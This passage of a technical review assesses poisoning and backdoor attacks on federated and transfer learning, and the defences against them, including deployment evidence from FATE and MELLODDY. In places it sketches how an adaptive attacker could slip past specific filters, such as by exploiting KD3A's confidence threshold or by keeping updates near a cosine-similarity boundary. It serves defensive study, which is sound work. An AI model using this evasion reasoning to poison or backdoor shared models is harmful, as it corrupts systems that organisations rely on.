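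The published paper also gives a second, conflicting explanation, that FoolsGold keeps updates close to the average and penalises outliers, and that FB-FTL benefits because its updates stay close to the honest average. Its next paragraph calls the same updates "unique outliers". The explanation based on the weights is more convincing because it rests on a measurement and matches how FoolsGold works. But if the malicious updates are outliers in direction, Flame should have removed them, and on most datasets it did not.

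Both descriptions could be true over different periods, though Arazzi and colleagues did not test this explanation. Suppose an honest update is a common direction plus random variation, while a malicious one is the common direction plus a small constant bias. In a single round, the variation hides the bias. When updates are added up over 25 rounds, the common part and the bias each grow 25-fold, but the random part grows only about fivefold. The honest totals therefore become more alike, and the malicious total begins to stand out. FoolsGold uses updates from past rounds, while Flame uses those from the current round.

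### Telling unusual clients from malicious ones

Filters also work less well when honest clients' data differ. *FedSurrogate* (2026) argues that Flame often mistakes honest clients for attackers in this case and that the noise it adds lowers accuracy, while FoolsGold can penalise honest updates that happen to align. The paper makes these criticisms to introduce a competing defence, but independent figures are consistent with them.

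*Defending the Edge* (2025) tested defences against Neurotoxin, an attack that hides a backdoor in parameters that honest training rarely changes, using CIFAR-10 images divided unevenly among clients ($\alpha = 0.2$). The attack succeeded 89.3% of the time against Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, 68.5% against FoolsGold and 47.8% against DeepSight. The paper's own defence, FeRA, cut the rate to 1.7%. Model accuracy was 84.1% with FeRA and 88.3% with no defence.

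FeRA became less effective as the data became more uneven. At $\alpha = 0.1$, eight attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time on average, and three of them succeeded between 12.8% and 18.7% of the time. That is still a strong result, but in these tests the extractor was trainable and all clients' dog photos came from the same collection. Clients from different domains would have dog photos that differ in appearance as well as number.

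Several recent defences give the server some reference for honest behaviour:

- *GShield* (2025) begins with rounds that it assumes are free of attackers and learns from them what honest updates look like.
- Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume that the server knows at least two honest clients. The server reduces each update to two numbers, groups updates that lie close together, and uses the known clients to identify the honest group.
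- *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) has the server create synthetic data and compare how well the clients' models perform on them.
- Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, feed random noise into each client's model and look for unusual activity in its layers, so the server needs no test data.

Each reference the server uses to judge updates can mislead it when domains differ. In *GShield*, a client whose records were false from the start would help define normal behaviour. Two known hospitals with the same type of scanner may be a poor guide to an honest hospital with another type. Zhang and colleagues try to recover such honest outliers by generating artificial updates that connect them to the main group. One version of the synthetic-data test accepts a model only if its loss is below the median. If all ten clients were honest, that rule would still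 flag five of them, most likely those whose data least resembled the synthetic records.

None of these methods suits the bank and the retailer. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) notes that detection is harder when clients' models differ in architecture and number of parameters as well as in data. The two firms differ in all three, and there is no third firm whose update could help show which of two conflicting updates is poisoned.

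### Softening the labels before federated training begins

KDk acts earlier, while the server trains the extractor on public data. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. KDk uses a second model, the teacher, to find the $k$ classes that best fit the image. It then subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the correct class's probability and divides it equally among the other $k-1$ classes. With $k = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a photo of a cat might get the label 0.70 cat, 0.15 dog and 0.15 deer.

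An extractor trained on such labels separates the classes less sharply. Arazzi and colleagues expected this to weaken FB-FTL, because a trigger built from the features of cats would also pick up features of other classes. The preprint reports one setting for each dataset, the strongest that did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

| Dataset | $k$ | $\varepsilon$ | Attack success without KDk | Attack success with KDk | Loss of accuracy (points) |
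|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.45 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 3 | 0.40 | 73.3% | 61.1% | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 3 | 0.30 | 72.1% | 32.2% | 0.2 |
| GTSRB | 5 | 0.60 | 86.5% | 82.2% | 0.5 |

The published version varies $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.6 and concludes that KDk can hardly suppress the attack without a large loss of accuracy. In its SVHN tests, however, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the attack's success from 61% to 32%, while accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 93.0%. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, stronger settings also reduced both the attack's success and accuracy, but most attacks on those datasets still worked, according to the preprint's figures.

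Exactly how much KDk lowers accuracy on SVHN is uncertain. Both versions of the paper report 89.6% accuracy for the attacked model without KDk. With KDk, the preprint reports 89.4%, while the published version reports 93% or more. Something else must have changed between the experiments, but the paper does not explain what.

The defence may have worked best on SVHN because photos in that dataset often show other digits beside the labelled one. Arazzi and colleagues think that soft labels make the model give more weight to these neighbouring digits, which stay visible when a trigger covers the main digit. If so, the benefit may not carry over to images with a single object.

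KDk changes the extractor and not the updates, although the published paper describes it as filtering malicious information out of updates. Because it changes the extractor, it could also weaken a trigger that works without any poisoning. It offers little protection against false public labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a dog mislabelled as a cat still has a label of 0.70 for cat.

### Weighting source domains by agreement

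KDk assumes the source data are sound. *KD3A* (Feng, You and colleagues, 2020) lets a party with unlabelled data learn from several source domains, some of which may be irrelevant or malicious. All the parties have the same kind of input, so this is federated domain adaptation, which falls under the broad definition of federated transfer learning but not the two-party one.

Each source trains a model on its own labelled data and sends it to the target party, which runs all the models on its own images:

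1. For each image, the target ignores models whose confidence is below a threshold, which rises from about 0.8 to 0.95 during training.
2. The remaining models vote, and the target discards those that disagree with the winning class.
3. The target averages the predictions of the models that are left and uses the result as a label for the image.

The target then calculates how much each source contributes to agreement. Let $n_i$ be the number of models that support the label of image $i$, and let $p_i$ be their average confidence in it. The quality of a set of sources $S$, and the contribution of source $k$, are

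$$Q(S) = \sum_i n_i\,p_i, \qquad \text{CF}_k = Q(S) - Q(S \setminus \{k\})$$

where $S \setminus \{k\}$ is the set without source $k$. A source's weight in the final model is proportional to its number of records times $\text{CF}_k$.

Suppose A and B label an image "cat" with confidences of 0.95 and 0.93, and C labels it "dog" with 0.96. "Cat" wins, and the quality is 2 × 0.94 = 1.88. Without C, the quality would still be 1.88, so C contributes nothing. Without A, C's label would beat B's and the quality would be 0.96, so A contributes 0.92, and so does B. If all three have equally many records and this pattern holds across the images, A and B each get half of the weight that goes to the sources.

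Feng and colleagues tested the method on DomainNet, which has 345 classes of objects in six styles, including photographs, clip art and quick doodles. To simulate a malicious source, they gave false labels to 15%, 30% or 50% of the photographs. They compared their weights with two alternatives, one based on the distance between domains and one called information gain. They also compared them with leaving out the malicious source. The table shows average accuracy on the target domains.

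| Bad source | Distance | Information gain | Agreement (KD3A) | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 15% false labels | 50.5% | 50.5% | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Photographs, 30% false labels | 49.8% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.7% |
| Photographs, 50% false labels | 47.6% | 46.3% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| Doodles, honest labels | 57.9% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 58.3% |

The distance between domains depends only on the inputs, so it can't reveal false labels. Agreement can reveal them, and the target gave a weight of only about 5% to the source with 30% false labels. When 15% or 30% of the labels were false, weighting the source by agreement worked even better than discarding it, since most of its labels were correct. The table has no result for photographs with correct labels, so it doesn't show how much the attack reduced accuracy in total.

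All three methods gave the doodles a low weight although their labels were honest. This did no harm in the test, where accuracy was slightly higher without the doodles, but it would matter if the target's data resembled them. A source loses weight when the others' confident predictions differ from its own, or when its own predictions are rarely confident, even if its model is the only one that classifies the target's data well. Malicious sources can also manipulate agreement easily if they form the majority. The methods cannot compare sources when there is only one, as with the bank and the retailer.

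Backdoors would pass too, because the models vote on ordinary images without the trigger.

### Vetting pretrained models

If a server adopts a corrupted feature extractor, it cannot rely on filters that compare clients, because the clients are honest. The server has to test or change the extractor, and the evidence on both approaches comes from ordinary, non-federated transfer learning.

Yao and colleagues, who introduced latent backdoors, tried four defences. These included Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign every input to one class, and pruning, which removes neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. Only retraining several layers worked, and it can reduce accuracy. Jia and colleagues tested three defences against BadEncoder: Neural Cleanse, a detector trained on examples of clean and corrupted models, and a defence with a provable guarantee.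 They judged all three insufficient.

Retraining is hard to use as a defence when the extractor is frozen. The server freezes it partly because the clients have too few records to retrain it well, and unfreezing it would also let a malicious client add a new trigger. The server could instead retrain the extractor itself on trusted public data before freezing it. This would prevent clients from adding triggers to the extractor, but an existing backdoor may survive if the model already fits the public data so well that training barely changes it.

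### Combining predictions

Parties that exchange predictions can also use robust rules. Yu and colleagues review two earlier systems, Cronus and FedGEMS, whose designers reported that the systems withstood several poisoning attacks. But those attacks came from research on model parameters and did not target the information that predictions carry about which classes resemble each other, so the tests may have been too easy.

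Yu and colleagues' own defence estimates the honest prediction, measures how far each party's prediction is from that estimate, and gives distant parties less weight. In the earlier bear example, the honest scores were 2.0, 1.4 and −0.4, and the third party replaced its score with −40, which lowered the average from 1.0 to −12.2. To illustrate the defence with a simpler rule than the one Yu and colleagues use, suppose the median serves as the estimate and each party's weight is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance from the median. The weights are then 0.63, 1 and 0.02, and the weighted average is about 1.04.

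The same rule reduces the influence of an honest party that disagrees with the others. With the original score of −0.4, the third party gets a weight of 0.36, and the combined score rises from 1.0 to 1.26. If that party is the only one that can recognise bears, the others learn less from it.

Yu and colleagues report that their defence resisted several attacks, including their own, on MNIST digits. Handwritten digits are a simple test, and the parties' models probably agree about most of them. Models from parties in different domains would agree less, which would make the honest estimate less reliable.

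### Checking updates without reading them

Nearly all these defences require someone to read the updates or predictions, which much of federated learning's privacy technology exists to prevent. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* that filters depend on telling clients' data apart, which privacy methods try to make impossible.

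Recent systems try to protect both privacy and against poisoning by splitting the server's job between two servers that do not collude. Clients encrypt their updates, and the servers jointly calculate how similar each update is to a reference without either server seeing the updates. It is hard to do this without leaking information. ShieldFL, an earlier system of this kind, hides the updates by adding random noise, but it adds the same noise to all of them. If two clients' values are 3 and 5 and the noise is 7, the masked values are 10 and 12. The difference is still 2, so a malicious client that knows its own value is 3 can work out that the other is 5.

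Wu, Luo and colleagues propose new procedures for comparing directions and for checking that a client has scaled its encrypted update to the standard length. They report that their system resists poisoning even when clients' data differ. If one server is malicious, the clients' data stay private, but that server can falsify the result of the check.

In the two-party protocol, a length check on encrypted numbers could stop a dishonest bank from sending very long representations, but it could not stop the bank from reversing the representations of the 20 students in the earlier example. Checking the direction of the representations would not help much either, because the retailer has no other party's representations of those students to compare them with.

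### Attackers who know the defence

None of the tests of FB-FTL against defences used an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows which defence the server uses and designs the attack to get past it. The attacker chose the trigger before federated training and did not tune it to Krum, Flame or KDk. The filters did poorly even though the attack was not designed to evade them, and KDk's success on SVHN may not hold against an attack that is.

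The tests of KD3A also used a fairly passive attacker, which only mislabelled a fixed share of its photographs. A smarter one could exploit the confidence threshold. Suppose A and B label an image as a cat with confidences of only 0.70 and 0.75, while the malicious source C labels it as a dog with 0.95. If the threshold is 0.9, only C's vote counts, so the false label wins. C also gets nearly all the credit, because without it no confident prediction would remain. An attacker that labelled easy images correctly and difficult ones falsely could gain weight while misleading the target.

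*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive attack on horizontal federated learning. The malicious clients use the previous round's overall update to estimate which updates the server will accept. They pick a direction near the edge of the accepted range and alter it slightly, so that small errors accumulate over many rounds. For example, a filter that requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the average update accepts any update within about 26 degrees of it, so an accepted update can have a component perpendicular to the average equal to 44% of its length.

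The researchers tested the attack on 12 defences, including Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, FoolsGold and Flame, and describe it as a significant threat to all of them. They define its success as one minus the model's accuracy, so a model that is 80% accurate with no attacker would already score 20%. The attack also requires malicious clients to write their updates directly, and a participant that can only falsify its records has much less control over its update.

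Few new defences have been tested against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. The synthetic-data defence is an exception, as it was tested against eleven attacks, including a strong adaptive one. The attackers in *EnCAgg* can switch between honest and malicious behaviour from round to round, but they do not know how the server combines updates. Yu and colleagues assume that attackers do know this, but the attack they describe does not use that knowledge. These results are also difficult to compare. *BackFed* (2025), a standard set of tests for backdoor attacks, reports that differences between experimental set-ups had prevented fair comparisons.

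Recent tests with clients from different domains are harder to find, and the clearest example is a study of an attack. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) uses benchmarks with real domain shift to study clients that keep adapting their models to new, unlabelled data after training. The attack caused lasting harm to many honest clients, and basic defences had difficulty detecting it.

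## What deployed systems and surveys show

Software for federated transfer learning is publicly available, and ten drug companies have trained models together in a closely related way. These examples show that the technique can work outside the laboratory, but they are little evidence of how often anyone tries to poison it. The most realistic tests of poisoning are simulations of large federations, where many attacks become less reliable. Those results are less reassuring for a federation of only a few organisations, because each member has much more influence over the model.

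### Where organisations use it

The clearest route from the two-party protocol to practical use is FATE, open-source software from the Chinese online bank WeBank. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2021), who built it for cross-silo use, describe it as the first production-oriented platform for federated learning. In cross-silo use, the clients are organisations with large datasets rather than phones. FATE's documentation lists federated transfer learning alongside the horizontal and vertical kinds, and one FATE component implements the two-party protocol. A bank could therefore run the protocol, though the published code is not evidence that any bank does.

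The evidence of use is better in drug discovery. From June 2019 to May 2022, ten pharmaceutical companies trained models together in a project called MELLODDY, on a platform from the AI company Owkin. They wanted to predict how molecules would behave in assays, which are laboratory tests of biological effects. According to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022), the data covered more than 20 million molecules and 40,000 assays.

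The companies compete with one another and would not disclose which assays they ran. So they trained a shared representation of molecules, which each company used in models for its own private assays (*Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning*, 2022). After each training step, the platform combined the companies' gradients under cryptographic protection (*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*).

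Whether this counts as federated transfer learning depends on the definition. The companies had the same kind of input but different labels and mostly different molecules, which matches none of the three cases in Yang and colleagues' table. Owkin calls it federated multi-task learning. Guo and colleagues use a broader scheme that does include it, since they classify horizontal learning with different sets of labels as federated transfer learning.

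The preprint *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that each of the ten companies improved its own models overall. This is good evidence that a shared representation can help competitors, but weak evidence that nobody poisoned it, because an overall improvement could hide damage to a few of the thousands of assays. Since the assays were secret, no company could judge whether another's labels were true. The project was also a demonstration, according to its official description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

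Guo and colleagues also list applications in recommendation, medical image classification and financial services, including credit scoring and fraud detection. They cite research papers on methods, not records of hospitals or banks using them. Large-scale everyday use is easier to find in horizontal federated learning. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* gives the example of Google's keyboard, which can learn from many phones to improve its suggestions.

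### Why a lack of reported attacks would prove little

With so few deployments, a year without a reported poisoning incident would not be surprising even if attacks were fairly common. If, for illustration, 20 federations run for a year and each has a 5% chance of being attacked, the chance that none is attacked is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If victims notice and disclose only one attack in five, each federation has a 1% chance of producing a report, and the chance of no reports rises to $0.99^{20}$, or 82%.

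Victims would probably also miss many attacks, since backdoors barely affect accuracy on ordinary inputs and a model can get worse for reasons other than an attack. Even a company that identified an attack might not report it publicly, because doing so could expose confidential work or damage a partnership.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* gives "real-world examples" of malicious clients who tamper with the models on connected devices or insert biased data into healthcare applications. It names no victim, system or date for either example, so they are better read as illustrations than as reports of actual attacks.

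### Testing attacks under more realistic conditions

Without incident records, researchers have tried to make their simulations more like deployed systems. An influential example is *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022). In its first version, the researchers criticised earlier experiments for using impractically high shares of malicious clients and giving attackers unrealistic abilities. The published version concentrates on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. They concluded that production systems were more robust than the established view held. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of such systems but also a stake in the conclusion.

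Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with a wider range of data in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They reviewed existing software, then ran simulations with TFLlib, a testing framework they built. Despite the phrase "in the wild" in the title, they did not observe attacks on running systems.

One review covers 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three have a built-in defence against poisoning, such as Krum. FATE offers several ways to protect privacy but has no built-in defence against poisoning. The review considers only what the software provides, and an operator could add a defence.

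Chen and colleagues' simulations assume that an attacker controls between 1% and 10% of clients and cannot see honest clients' updates. The server picks clients at random, so the attacker cannot choose when to take part. If the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, they calculate that an attacker would need to control at least 71 to be 99% sure of having four or more in a given round. Experiments that guarantee several malicious clients in every round therefore make a strong assumption.

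They also calculate, less convincingly, that an attack has a $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, chance of lasting five rounds, which they call almost impossible. That figure is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has a 67% chance of having at least one picked in any given round, and so a 13% chance of having at least one picked in each of five consecutive rounds.

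Chen and colleagues then compared two conditions:

| Setting | Ideal condition | Practical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' data | Evenly divided, except for one dataset that was already split by client | Unevenly divided ($\alpha = 0.9$) |
| Clients' devices | Equally fast | Some slower, so they train less |
| Uploads | Always arrive | Sometimes fail |
| Malicious clients | 1% to 10% | 1% to 10% |
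| Clients per round | 10 of 100, chosen at random | 10 of 100, chosen at random |
| Combining updates | Plain federated averaging | Plain federated averaging |

They also changed how they measured success. Many studies report the attack success rate after the final round, which can be unusually high or low. Chen and colleagues average it over the last tenth of the rounds, and measure how much it varies:

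$$\mu = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R} a_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}(a_t-\mu)^2}$$

Here $R$ is the set of final rounds and $a_t$ is the attack success rate in round $t$. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time in half of these rounds and 10% of the time in the other half, then $\mu$ is 50% and $\sigma$ is 40 percentage points. A test that stopped on one of the 90% rounds would give a success rate of 90%.

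In the ideal condition, several backdoor attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the six datasets. In the practical condition, the results depended much more on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs stayed effective, while three others had much lower success rates. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, the distributed attack DBA had a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, so an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 photos, film reviews and news articles.

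Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk. Their results support this for some attacks, but do not show that unrealistic attacker shares cause the overstatement. According to the published settings, both conditions used the same share and the same random selection. Attackers with at most 10% of clients did very well in the ideal condition, so a small share did not greatly hinder them when the clients were alike. Differences in data, devices or connections weakened the attacks, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the three.

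Failed uploads and shorter training, rather than uneven data, could have weakened the malicious clients' influence in the practical condition. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* reports that differences between clients' data make poisoning worse, and FB-FTL succeeded more often when the data became more uneven, with $\alpha$ falling from 0.5 to 0.2. The data in the practical condition was much less uneven, with $\alpha$ at 0.9. Testing one setting at a time would help to identify the cause.

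Model replacement may also have failed because of the rules of the test. The attack works by enlarging the malicious update until it dominates the average, and Chen and colleagues excluded such enlargement from their realistic attacker's methods. They did not publish the exact settings of each attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the original attack remained. They also withheld their results on attacks that lower overall accuracy because those results were incomplete. Their study therefore extends the work of Shejwalkar and colleagues to backdoors but does not repeat it.

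### From a hundred phones to a few organisations

Chen and colleagues limit their experiments to cross-device learning, in which many phones or similar devices train one model. FATE and MELLODDY are cross-silo systems, with a few organisations as clients. The argument that attackers will control only a small share of clients depends on many devices being costly to take over and on the server leaving most of them out of each round. In a small federation, an attacker may need to control only one organisation, which will usually take part in every round.

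The following table assumes equal numbers of records and one malicious client.

| Federation | Rounds the attacker joins | Its weight in those rounds | Its average weight over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clients, 10 chosen per round | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 organisations, all taking part | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 organisations, all taking part | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 organisations, both taking part | 100% | 50% | 50% |

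The attacker has the same weight in a single round in the first two cases, but in the second case it can renew its attack every round, so honest clients never have a round without it in which their training might erase a backdoor. In the earlier tests on news articles, a single malicious client rarely succeeded in a federation of 100 clients but almost always succeeded in a federation of ten.

The organisations may also have very different amounts of data. Someone who broke into the systems of a hospital with 60% of the records would control most of each new model. FB-FTL's design, with one malicious client in ten, is therefore more plausible for a group of hospitals than for a network of phones.

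In other respects, a small federation is easier to protect. Its members know one another, sign contracts and can demand an audit, while a company that trains on millions of phones can do little to vet their owners. An attacker cannot easily get a fake hospital admitted. Deliberate attacks by members may therefore be less likely, though a contract does not stop an intruder or a dishonest employee. Chen and colleagues' results cannot be used to estimate either the chance of an attack on a small federation or the harm it would do.

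Those simulations resemble the bank and the retailer's case even less, since the two have no other clients to dilute a false update. Chen and colleagues' advice on measurement would still help them. An attack on the retailer's scores matters more if it persists across rounds and leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, and an experiment on the two-party protocol could measure both persistence and accuracy.

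### What the surveys rest on

Surveys mostly collect the same experiments, so they do little to fill the gap left by missing deployment data. Hallaji and colleagues make the strongest claim about security, writing that adding transfer learning overcomes basic constraints of federated learning, "particularly in terms of security". But the constraint they then describe, that clients must record similar features, limits who can take part and has little to do with attacks. They report no experiment that compares security with and without transfer.

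Two of the methods they review offer partial support. The protocol by Sharma and colleagues can detect a party that cheats during the calculation but not one that enters false records. The review describes the other method, distillation, as making federated learning more resilient. Later work by Roux and colleagues supports this for clients that send probabilities, but clients in the frozen-extractor setting send parameters.

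Hallaji and colleagues predict the threats to federated transfer learning from those that federated learning and transfer learning share. They expect it to be most vulnerable to backdoors, deceptive inputs, and attacks that infer private features or reveal whose records a model was trained on. This is a reasonable way to start when direct evidence is scarce, but it may miss some threats because a combined system can inherit a weakness from just one of the two methods.

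In later experiments, ordinary backdoor triggers, which threaten both federated learning and transfer learning, almost always failed against a frozen extractor. Label flipping, which the survey discusses as a threat to federated learning, can still affect the layers that clients train. The survey's list of threats to transfer learning does not cover the attack by Mehra and colleagues on domain adaptation. Combining two methods can block some attacks and make new ones possible, so researchers have to test the combination.

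Guo and colleagues provide a much larger catalogue, but most of it concerns horizontal learning. They treat each participant as a source of knowledge when it sends an update and as a target when it receives one. By this definition, ordinary federated averaging can count as federated transfer learning, and their tables of methods include it. The definition does make clear that any participant can pass on false knowledge and any other can receive it. But because it is so broad, the length of the catalogue is a poor measure of how much is known about the case of two parties with different features.

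*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* is more recent and explains how its sources were chosen. Its researchers screened 2,002 papers and kept 217, partly based on an impact score. The survey briefly describes transfer learning as a hybrid of horizontal and vertical learning. It also finds that poisoning dominated research on attacks in 2023 and 2024. This measures researchers' interest, not how often attacks happen, and selecting papers by impact may favour those that report dramatic successes.

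Surveys can also repeat an experiment's assumptions uncritically. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rates label flipping as a high risk, citing experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues. It describes the malicious clients in those tests, 10% to 40% of the total, as a small number. Chen and colleagues consider 10% the realistic upper limit for a network of phones, but in a federation of three organisations with equal amounts of data, a single dishonest member has a third of the weight.
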